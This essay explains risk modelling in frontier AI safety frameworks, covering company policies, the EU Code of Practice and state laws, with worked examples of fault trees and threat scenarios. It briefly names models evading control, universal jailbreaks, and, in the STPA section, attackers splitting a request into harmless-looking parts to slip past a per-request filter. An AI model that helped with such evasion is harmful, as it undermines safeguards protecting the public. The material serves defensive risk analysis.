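# What makes the risk modelling in frontier AI safety frameworks credible

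## Safety frameworks and the risk models inside them

A safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer explains publicly how it will identify, assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) defines these frameworks as corporate policies that outline a company's risk management practices and justify how those practices keep risk at an acceptable level. To justify its practices, a company needs a risk model, which is an account of how an AI model could lead to harm, combined with an estimate of how likely and how severe that harm is.

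In most frameworks, the developer makes conditional promises. It names a capability threshold, a level of model ability that calls for stronger safeguards, closer study or a halt, and tests whether its models have reached it. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons and use them. For models at that level, Anthropic promises to maintain automated filters on dangerous requests, keep testing whether users can get round them, and protect the model against theft. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organisation that evaluates AI models, found safeguards on deployment in all twelve of the frameworks it covered, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions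 for halting development in eight.

Safety frameworks deliberately cover a narrow range of risks. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), most concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, advanced cyber capabilities and advanced autonomous behaviour, while a minority also cover risks such as unlawful discrimination at scale. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, explains this selection partly by marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists, in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). It considers a framework most useful where a model would do more than replace existing tools that are about as effective, and where the damage to public safety could be severe.

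### How twelve companies came to publish frameworks

METR introduced the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. Adoption spread through the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. According to AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company committed to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France.

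The commitments are closely related to risk modelling, although the term does not appear in them. Companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and to explain how they chose those thresholds. They agreed to proceed with a model only if they judged that residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place, would stay below the threshold. In the extreme case, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. A company cannot meaningfully keep that promise without some way to estimate residual risk.

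Four more companies joined later, bringing the signatories to twenty. By December 2025, METR counted twelve with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories that had published no such framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

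The deadline set at the Seoul summit probably prompted some of the twelve frameworks. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) dates more than half of the frameworks to 2025, the year of the French summit. But the deadline cannot account for Anthropic's policy, which came eight months before the Seoul summit, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* exempted developers that had already published frameworks. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have since drawn on the frameworks, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, so a practice that began as voluntary now has some legal weight.

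### Frameworks, model cards and risk reports

A framework is a general policy that covers models that do not exist yet. A company may revise it often. Anthropic, for example, issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026. Anyone who wants to know how much risk a particular model poses has to look in other documents.

A model card describes a single model, including its intended uses and limitations. Developers of frontier models now often release them with a longer version, the system card, which includes the results of safety tests. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that organisations adopt these documents unevenly and that most do not list possible misuses systematically.

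A risk report applies the framework to the models a developer currently has. Anthropic added risk reports to its policy in February 2026 and commits to publishing one every three to six months, separately from its model releases. Each report must specify the threat models, meaning the ways a model might cause catastrophic harm, and give evidence about each model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards. For every threat model, Anthropic must also analyse the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it, whereas a system card can present many test results without reaching that conclusion.

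Outsiders can write risk reports too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the risks from misaligned AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all took part in the pilot exercise.

A complete risk model may be spread over several documents. The thresholds are usually in the framework and the test results in a system card. The reasoning that connects them may be in a risk report, if the developer publishes one.

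### Hazard, harm and risk

Risk analysts have struggled to define their own terms. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, recalled that the newly formed Society for Risk Analysis set up a committee to define "risk". After four years, the committee gave up and suggested that each author define the word and explain the definition clearly.

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), an international guide for people who draft standards, provides workable definitions for safety work. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, a hazard as a potential source of harm, and risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Some management standards define risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, which includes opportunities as well as losses. Ziosi and colleagues prefer the safety definition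 for frontier AI because the aim there is to protect people, not to meet a company's targets.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between hazard and risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard whether someone crosses it in a rowboat or a liner, but the risk is great in the rowboat and small in the liner because the safeguards differ. Kaplan and Garrick add that safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes, but never zero.

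They then break the question "What is the risk?" into three:

1. What can happen?
2. How likely is it?
3. What are the consequences?

An answer to the first question is a scenario, a chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm. The second asks for its likelihood and the third for its severity. Kaplan's own illustration is a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01%, which would cause $100,000 of damage and two injuries. In symbols, each scenario *s* has a probability *p* and a consequence *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

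*R* = {(*s*ᵢ, *p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)}, for *i* = 1, 2, …, *N*

Kaplan and Garrick consider it misleading to shorten this to "probability times consequence", as many people do. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both have an expected loss of one death, yet hardly anyone would regard them as alike. Kaplan and Garrick would keep probability and consequence separate and plot a curve that gives, for each level of damage, the probability of damage at least that great. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risks from AI, because the most concerning scenarios are at the high-damage end of the curve and an average does not show them.

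No list of scenarios is complete. Critics of a well-known American study of reactor safety said they worried less about the accidents it covered than about the ones its analysts had not thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point and proposed an extra category, "other", to which the analyst must also assign a probability. In estimating that probability, the analyst can always use the fact that no such event has happened so far. This is weak evidence for frontier AI, which has only a few years of operating history.

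### Scenario building and risk estimation

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines risk modelling as the combination of scenario building and risk estimation. Scenario building lays out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, and risk estimation assigns them a likelihood and a severity, in numbers where possible and otherwise in ranked categories.

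One of their examples shows why an analyst needs both. A developer releases a model without sufficient safeguards. The model can write highly convincing phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords. The analyst first asks whether criminals adapt the model for attacks and, if so, whether existing defences miss the new method. If they do, the next question is whether the attackers compromise critical infrastructure. The possible outcomes range from minor disruption to widespread failure of the power grid.

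The chain alone is a plausible story that shows where someone could intervene. But a reader cannot tell from it whether grid failure is a one-in-a-hundred or a one-in-a-billion event, and so cannot decide how much to spend on preventing it. If the developer instead gives only a number, such as a one-in-a-thousand chance of grid failure, nobody can check it, work out which safeguard would reduce it, or revise it when circumstances change.

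The two become useful when combined. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of criminals adapting the model is 50%, the chance of defences then missing the attack is 20%, and the chance of a missed attack reaching the grid and disabling it is 1%. The overall risk is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. An engineer who disputes the 20% can say so, and can see that cutting it to 10% through better detection would halve the risk. The arithmetic is seldom this simple, because each figure is conditional on the step before it and real attackers learn from their failures.

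### Why a capability score does not measure risk

Much of what developers publish is scores on tests of model ability. Touzet and colleagues argue that these scores are inputs to a risk model and cannot be its output, because a capability is a source of risk rather than the risk itself.

In the phishing example, a developer might find that a new model's messages deceive 60% of volunteers in a trial, compared with 30% for the previous model. This result should raise the estimate for the step at which defences fail, but it doesn't measure how many criminals would use the model, how strong a grid operator's security is, or how much damage a blackout would do. Two models with identical scores can also pose very different risks if one is available to anybody and the other only to vetted customers. The score may also be an imperfect measure of the capability itself, since success on a benchmark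 can depend on several abilities at once.

There are still decent reasons to build a framework around capabilities. A developer can test a model's capabilities before release, when it cannot yet observe the harm the model will do. The Seoul commitments explicitly allow thresholds based on capabilities. Some developers also derive their thresholds from scenarios. In the excerpts that METR collected, Google DeepMind describes identifying the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then setting each threshold at the minimum capabilities a model would need to follow such a path. If the analysis of the paths is sound, a score that crosses such a threshold carries information about risk. But the *International AI Safety Report 2025* notes that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world impact.

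### Two meanings of "threat modelling"

The term "threat modelling" can cause confusion because people use it to mean different things. In computer security, the computer system is what is at risk, and threat modelling means working out who might break into it, by what route, and what they would take.

In safety frameworks, the AI model is the source of danger and society is at risk. METR describes threat models in these frameworks as plausible pathways by which frontier systems may cause catastrophic harm. The harm may involve a human adversary, such as a terrorist who asks a model for help with a pathogen, or a model that acts against its developer's intentions. Touzet and colleagues use "threat model" more narrowly, for the part of risk modelling in which an adversary usually intends the harm, though they acknowledge that some sources include threats without an adversary.

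Security threat modelling and societal risk modelling both cover the theft of a model. A security team studies how thieves could copy the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour, from the company's servers. An analyst of societal risk treats the theft as one step in a longer path, because thieves who run their own copy can remove the safeguards and use the model for an attack. A company may have an excellent threat model of its servers but no account of what happens after the theft.

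### When a risk model is credible

Kaplan and Garrick argue that risk is relative to what the observer knows. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who had a rattlesnake in his mailbox. If asked, he would have said that reaching inside wasn't risky, but the people who put the snake there knew it was. Developers know far more about their models than the public does, so outsiders can learn little from a bare assurance that risk is low and need the information behind it.

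A risk model is credible if an informed outsider can follow its steps from hazard to harm, see the evidence for each step, and say what finding would change the conclusion. The phishing calculation meets the first condition but not the second, because its percentages are invented. It also meets the third. If a trial showed that defences miss 80% of such attacks instead of 20%, the estimate would rise from one in a thousand to four in a thousand, and a developer that had promised to stay below two in a thousand would have to act.

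A risk model that is credible in this sense can still be wrong, but because the analyst has set out every step, someone else has a fair chance of finding the mistake. A credible model also need not conclude that the risk is low. Vague language undermines credibility more than an honest error does. Stelling and colleagues found commitments worded so loosely that outsiders would struggle to predict what a company would decide or to tell whether it had kept its word.

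Anthropic's policy applies a similar standard to redacted risk reports. It classes a report as "significantly redacted" when someone with only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions. If such a report also covers models that have crossed Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, the company must give a fuller version to at least one external reviewer, who publishes an assessment of the reasoning and the redactions.

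## What laws, codes and company policies require

Developers published their first safety frameworks voluntarily and largely decided for themselves what a risk model should contain. The European Union and three American states have since introduced rules. The European rules are the most detailed about risk modelling and require scenarios, estimates and a reasoned case that the risk is acceptable. The American laws mainly require a developer to publish a framework and follow it, although Illinois will also require an annual audit starting in 2028.

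### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". Systemic risk is risk that is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps).

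The European Commission released a Code of Practice on July 10, 2025 to help providers comply with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Signing it is voluntary, and providers may show compliance in other ways. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's duties for these providers took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could enforce them from August 2, 2026, for example by demanding access to a model or recalling it.

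The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the Code's chapter on safety and security. The drafters assumed the chapter would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for other risks its model could pose. Signatories develop scenarios for each risk, but the Code requires only that the number and level of detail be "appropriate".

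Measure 3.3 requires risk modelling, which the Code defines as a structured process for specifying the pathways through which a risk might materialise. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art methods, build on their scenarios and take account of the information they have gathered. That information includes past incidents, forecasts and expert interviews as well as the model's test results, so a developer cannot rely on test results alone.

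The Code is much more specific about model evaluations, which have their own appendix, than about risk modelling, which Measure 3.3 covers in three short points. Evaluations must be accurate in the test setting, indicate how the model behaves outside it, and be reproducible. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance, must at least match what the relevant malicious users could achieve. Testers must have enough time, which the Code suggests is at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Outside evaluators must normally run tests as well.

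Under Measure 3.4, signatories estimate the probability and severity of each harm. They may use numbers or words, and the Code's examples range from a single label such as "moderate" to a matrix that pairs a percentage range with a range of damage in euros. A single label merges probability and consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick objected to. A reader can't tell from "moderate" whether the developer expects frequent minor harm or a remote chance of catastrophe.

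### Acceptable risk and the report to the AI Office

Signatories also decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. For each of the four named risks, Measure 4.1 requires them to define measurable tiers based on model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. Adding risk estimates to the tiers is optional. Signatories must justify how the tiers keep risk acceptable, but the Code sets no maximum probability of catastrophe.

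The Code requires signatories to leave a safety margin when they apply their standard, but it does not specify how large the margin should be. The margin must allow for tests that underestimated the model, improvements in its capabilities after the assessment, and safeguards that users get round.

The phishing calculation shows why the size of the margin matters. Suppose the developer accepts a risk of at most two in a thousand and estimates the actual risk at one in a thousand, assuming that defences miss 20% of attacks, so its margin is a factor of two. If defences miss 40%, the risk is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.002, which is exactly the limit, and any higher miss rate would exceed it. Whether a factor of two is enough depends on how wrong the 20% estimate could be, so a signatory can't justify its margin without knowing the uncertainty in each step.

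A signatory may proceed only if it judges the risk acceptable. Otherwise, it must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

It reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, in a Model Report. This is where the Code comes closest to requiring a credible risk model. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for why the risk is acceptable, including the safety margin
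- the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold
- the results of the risk modelling, with assumptions and uncertainties about how people will use the model
- a comparison of the risk with safeguards in place and with the model fully elicited
- all evaluation results relevant to the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

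The second item matters most for credibility because it requires a company to say in advance what would prove it wrong. If any of those conditions occurs, the company must update the report. It must also send an update at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions, such as when the model has not changed.

The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model goes on the market, but it can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days. It sees the full text, except anything national security law requires the company to remove. For the public, signatories publish only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Outside researchers may therefore be unable to check a risk model that the regulator has in full.

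### What "state of the art" leaves undecided

The Code defines the state of the art as the forefront of relevant research, governance and technology, beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what providers accept at the time as the best way to assess and reduce these risks. Neither definition specifies a method of risk modelling or who decides when one method has overtaken another. A signatory that relies on a method as state of the art must record why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request. The company therefore makes the first judgement about whether a method qualifies, and the AI Office can question it.

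This flexibility makes sense because a code that prescribed a particular technique in 2025 could have locked companies into it after researchers had found something better. The Code also recognises new approaches that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. The drafters wanted the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for instance every two years.

But a requirement to match the forefront of a field demands little if the field is undeveloped. Jan and Charbel, who discussed the Code on the forum LessWrong in late 2025, found fewer than ten papers that modelled catastrophic risks from frontier AI. They thought most existing risk models were open to harsh criticism and worse than those in nuclear engineering and aviation. Their literature search was quick, done partly with Claude, and could not include work that companies keep private. Still, their findings suggest that a company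 could have met the standard in 2025 with a fairly crude model.

Jan and Charbel see this as an opportunity because, if outside researchers publish a better method, the Code should in theory oblige companies to use it. In practice, the AI Office would need some agreement among experts that the method was better. Such agreement may be hard to get, since Jan and Charbel note that risk estimates from experts and skilled forecasters have differed by a factor of about 100.

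### California, New York and Illinois

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it has been in force since January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the amendments brought the act much closer to California's law. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that this law also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but does not require a framework or an audit from developers until January 1, 2028.

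The main duties in all three states fall on large frontier developers, which are companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. All three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The definition sets a minimum severity but no minimum probability, and neither California nor New York specifies how likely a harm must be to count as "material".

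AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) lists ten matters that a framework must cover. The five closest to risk modelling are how the developer sets capability thresholds, applies safeguards, reviews both before deployment, uses third parties to assess risk, and manages risk from its own internal use of models. The other five are standards and best practice, updates to the framework, the security of unreleased model weights, safety incidents, and internal governance.

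New York's list is the same as California's, but its wording is a little stricter. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a framework "describes in detail" how the developer "handles" each matter, whereas a California framework "describes how" the developer "approaches" it. The words "in detail" may help New York to challenge a framework that says too little. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the law, while California's SB 53 authorises regulations only on federal substitutes for incident reporting. For Illinois, the summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) lists much the same matters, including risk assessment, safeguards, third-party evaluations and internal use.

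In California and New York, all ten items require a developer to describe a process, but none requires it to set out a scenario or estimate a probability. A developer could list its capability thresholds without explaining how a model that crossed one would cause harm.

A developer must publish a separate transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A large developer must include a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, but it need not include the test data or its reasoning. A large developer must also send state officials a summary of any assessment of risk from internal use, normally every three months.

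### Penalties and the Illinois audit

California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's amended RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Illinois has the same maximums. The original RAISE Act allowed $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. These fines are small for the companies concerned, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company above the $500 million revenue threshold.

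In both California and New York, a large developer breaks the law if it fails to comply with its own framework, and this legal duty may matter more than the fine. It makes previously voluntary commitments binding, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than a commitment to run a specific test before each release.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. This is the closest either law comes to a standard for the quality of a risk model. A company that called its risk negligible without any serious analysis might fail the reasonableness test. But only the state's attorney general can bring such a case, and would need to find out how little analysis the company had done.

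Illinois goes further by requiring an outside audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move away from relying solely on what developers report about themselves. New York's legislators also considered requiring an audit, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that they left the requirement out of the final law.

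From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year. As Levi and colleagues explain, the auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the developer's internal controls. The auditor must have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. In the audit report, the auditor must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send the report to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.

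This is an audit of compliance, not a review of whether the risk estimate is right. If a developer promises in its framework that specialists will review every biological risk assessment before release, an auditor can check that the reviews took place, but the developer could pass even if the specialists had overlooked the most likely route to a weapon. How much an auditor can usefully check depends on how much the developer has written down.

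### How detailed should a framework be?

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify*, a study of SB 53 by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others. The study lists the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. More broadly, it advises the state to use the law to generate evidence. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims.

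That approach favours frameworks detailed enough to verify. If a framework names the threat models, the tests and the result that would trigger stronger safeguards, an official can compare each with what the company did, which is impossible if it says only that the company "considers" biological risk. But the Carnegie study warns that governments which act too early may entrench ineffective policies, and a state that dictated particular tests could make the same mistake. A sensible compromise would be to require companies to specify their methods but let them change those methods and explain why. SB 53 already requires a published justification within 30 days of any material change to a framework.

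California may struggle to verify what developers tell it, because SB 53 gives officials summaries and incident reports but no general right to the underlying test results. The study concludes that the state needs a stronger system for evaluation and assessment. Since finishing their work on the study, one contributor has joined the state office that receives the reports, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law covers.

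### Anthropic's rules for its own risk reports

A company can also commit to more than the states require, as Anthropic did for its risk reports in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. That version took effect on February 24, 2026, and Anthropic has since revised it. Besides covering each threat model and the risk that remains after safeguards, a report under version 3.0 must explain how Anthropic chose its threat models, discuss how effective the safeguards are and assess the overall risk.

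Anthropic's policy has special rules for marginal-risk arguments, in which a developer claims that withholding its model would change little because competitors sell similar ones. Anthropic commits to acknowledging when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total. If risk across the industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on a marginal-risk argument to proceed, it must compare its capabilities and safeguards with those of competitors and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of proceeding and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

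The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally approve a report. If a marginal argument plays a major role in the report, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company, must also approve it.

Each report also reviews the period since the last one. Anthropic has to disclose noteworthy cases in which its safeguards differed from what it had described, and explain how they affected the level of risk. It must also reconsider decisions to deploy certain models internally between reports, in light of what it has learned since. This lets outsiders compare the company's earlier judgements with what happened.

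Version 3.0 is much less demanding about the estimate itself. It does not require Anthropic to give a probability or use any particular format, and it sets no ceiling on risk. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing its models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did, while version 3.0 requires it to explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic concedes that developers may have very different ideas of what good risk assessment is. About once a year, it commissions a third party to review whether it followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were sound. External reviewers examine the reasoning in a risk report only in some cases.

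The policy is also separate from Anthropic's legal compliance. It uses "catastrophic risk" more loosely than SB 53 does, and Anthropic deals with the statutory definition in other documents. Those documents are therefore the place to start when checking which promises California can enforce.

Of these five sets of rules, only the EU Code requires an estimate of probability, and none sets a maximum level of risk.

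| Source | Causal path | Probability | Stated tolerance | Supporting evidence | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Required, through scenarios and risk modelling | Required, in numbers or words | Company sets and justifies its own criteria | All relevant test results, sent to the AI Office | Outside evaluators test the model, with exceptions |
| California SB 53 | Not required | Not required | Capability thresholds only | Published summaries of assessments and results | Company discloses how far it used third parties |
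| New York RAISE Act | Not required | Not required | Capability thresholds only | Published summaries of assessments and results | Company discloses how far it used third parties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Not among the listed duties | Not among the listed duties | Capability thresholds only | Published summaries of assessments | Annual compliance audit from 2028 |
| Anthropic, policy version 3.0 | Required, through specified threat models | Not required | No fixed limit; company weighs risks against benefits | Test results and discussion of safeguards | Required for heavily redacted reports on highly capable models |

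## Threat models and the path from an AI model to harm

The EU Code and Anthropic's policy both require developers to set out the paths by which a model could lead to harm, but neither specifies what a complete threat model contains. Touzet and colleagues suggest that an analyst should at least name the hazard that starts the chain, the conditions that must already hold, the events in causal order, the points where defences may work or fail, and the final harm.

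When people misuse an AI model, the analyst also needs to know what they want, what they start with and how much the model helps them, which brings the total to seven parts. The table applies these parts to an invented case in which a small criminal group uses an AI model to break into a hospital chain's network, locks the patient records and demands a ransom.

| Part | Hospital example | What goes wrong without it |
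|---|---|---|
| Actor or failure | Four criminals with no state backing | The developer can't tell whether identity checks or account bans would stop them |
| Goal | A ransom payment | The analyst can't predict when the attackers would give up or switch targets |
| Starting resources | $20,000 and moderate hacking skill | Readers can't separate the model's contribution from what the group could already do |
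| Steps | Get in, spread through the network, lock records and backups | There is no obvious place to intervene |
| What the AI model changes at each step | The group gets in within days instead of months, but gains little in the ransom negotiation | The developer may guard a step where its model adds nothing |
| Defences met | The model's refusals, the hospitals' monitoring, their backups | The analyst treats every attempt as a success and overstates the risk |
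| Resulting harm | Hospitals turn away emergency patients for a week | Nobody can compare the risk with the developer's risk tolerance |

Anthropic's two threat models for chemical and biological weapons differ in the resources attackers start with. One concerns people with a basic technical background. The other concerns a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, that without AI help would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists in the world. Anthropic recommends a higher standard of protection against the team because it could put far more effort into getting round safeguards.

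Anthropic also fixes the point of comparison by asking what such a team would need in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed date, each new model might look like a small improvement on the last, even after the total help had become large.

The steps between a model and harm determine which safeguards make sense. In May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the main danger from weapons misuse came from large numbers of people reaching an unguarded model, and that a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets round a model's safeguards) was more likely than theft to make this happen. Someone who thinks theft is more likely can see where they disagree with Anthropic and which safeguard they would want back.

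Developers can sometimes observe how a model changes attacks instead of imagining it. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) covers real cases of abuse from December 2025 to August 2026 and measures uplift by speed, scale and depth. Anthropic considers the risk more pronounced across the attack as a whole than in finding and exploiting software flaws, which is what many commentators worry about most. Its reason is that AI lets attackers work faster, against more targets and with fewer resources. If that is right, a developer that tests only whether its model can exploit software flaws will miss much of the help that criminals get.

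### Four ways to map a path

Engineers in high-risk industries have developed several standard methods for mapping a path to harm, and Touzet and colleagues adapt them to AI.

A fault tree starts from the harm and works backwards. The analyst asks what must have happened for the harm to occur, and joins the causes with AND if all are necessary or OR if any one is enough. In the hospital case:

*records lost for a week* = (*stolen password* OR *unpatched software flaw*) AND *nobody notices the intruders* AND *backups fail*

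This tree has two minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of failures that produce the harm. Both contain the unnoticed intruders and the failed backups, but one also contains the stolen password and the other the software flaw. Better password security would therefore block only one route to the harm, while backups kept disconnected from the network would block both.

An event tree starts from a single event and moves forwards, branching each time a defence works or fails. Here the starting event might be the group asking the model for help with the break-in. If the developer's filter blocks the request, the path ends. If it doesn't, the hospitals may still notice and remove the intruders. If they don't notice, working backups would limit the disruption to perhaps a day. The hospitals lose their records for a week only if the backups also fail. Three of the tree's four outcomes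 are much milder than the one a worst-case story would describe.

A bow-tie diagram combines the two. The analyst puts a critical event in the middle, such as the criminals gaining control of the hospital network, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Defences that prevent the event, such as the model's refusals and the hospitals' software updates, go on the left, and those that limit the damage, such as backups and plans for working on paper, go on the right. This layout makes it easy to see if a developer has put all its effort into prevention and has no plan for what happens after a safeguard fails.

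In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst treats the system as a set of control loops, in which each controller gives instructions and receives feedback, and looks for instructions that would be unsafe in some circumstances. Suppose the developer's filter judges each request separately, and the criminals divide their attack into requests that look harmless. The filter approves every one, as its designers intended. A human team could spot the pattern, but it receives its summary a week later, after the attack. No component has broken, so an analyst who looked only for broken components would probably miss the problem. The remedy is better feedback, for example a monitor that examines many requests together.

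Analysts often combine these methods, for example by using an event tree for the sequence of an accident and a fault tree for the chance that each defence fails. This is a step towards the numerical estimates that a risk model also needs. But analysts still have to think of the scenarios themselves. The fault tree above, for instance, has no branch for a corrupted update from one of the hospitals' software suppliers.

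### Scenarios from Meta and xAI

Touzet and colleagues found that public scenarios for AI risks tend to focus on one domain and do not usually cover the whole chain from hazard to harm. Two frameworks from 2025 come closer than most.

In its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025), Meta worked backwards from catastrophic outcomes. For each outcome, it wrote threat scenarios that could lead to it, then identified the capabilities that would enable an attacker to carry them out. In one cyber outcome, an attack automated from beginning to end compromises a large company's network despite good security practice. In the matching scenario, a model conducts the whole operation, from getting into the network to finding and extracting sensitive data. The attacker aims to extort a ransom or steal trade secrets, quickly or for much less than criminals would charge for the same work.

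This scenario includes the goal, the steps and the defences, and it specifies how AI changes the cost, the speed and the need for human labour. Testers can also try it out on a simulated network. Its weakest part is the harm, because Meta did not explain how one such attack, or thousands of them, would become catastrophic. A company that pays a ransom has suffered a serious crime, but not a catastrophe, so a reader may accept everything up to the break-in and still doubt the outcome.

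xAI took a narrower approach to biological weapons in its *Risk Management Framework* (2025). It identified critical steps at which its models should withhold help: planning, getting round supply controls, obtaining materials, understanding the relevant theory and carrying out the laboratory methods. xAI was looking for bottlenecks, meaning steps that an attacker cannot easily avoid.

If an attacker must complete all five steps, the steps are joined by AND, as in a fault tree. A model that reliably withholds help with one difficult step may therefore stop an attacker who depends on that help. This reasoning fails if the attacker can get the help elsewhere, such as from a textbook, a skilled accomplice or a competitor's model.

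xAI's list is useful for designing filters because engineers can turn each step into a category of forbidden request. It is much less useful for estimating risk. It does not specify who the attacker is, what skills they start with or how much the model would speed up each step, and it ends in the laboratory, before anyone has used a weapon. An outsider could check whether the filters cover the five steps but would struggle to judge how much danger remains if one of them leaks.

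### Which risks developers leave out

Every developer has to leave some risks out, and the reasons it gives are part of the risk model. Meta's 2025 framework covered an outcome only if it met four tests. The outcome had to be catastrophic, and Meta had to be able to identify a causal path to it that testers could simulate. The outcome also had to be new, meaning that nobody could bring it about in the same way using existing tools without generative AI, and its effects had to be immediate or impossible to remedy.

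These tests keep the list short and the scenarios testable. But requiring a causal path excludes any harm whose path nobody has worked out yet, however severe. And requiring immediate or irreversible effects may exclude gradual harms, such as a slow loss of human influence over important decisions, until it is too late to reverse them.

Cohere, which sells language models mainly to businesses, required stronger evidence. Its *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (2025) concentrated on risks that the company could already observe or measure. It argued that research into possible future dangers, which many researchers would say include autonomous AI systems, often lacked clear threat models and mature methods.

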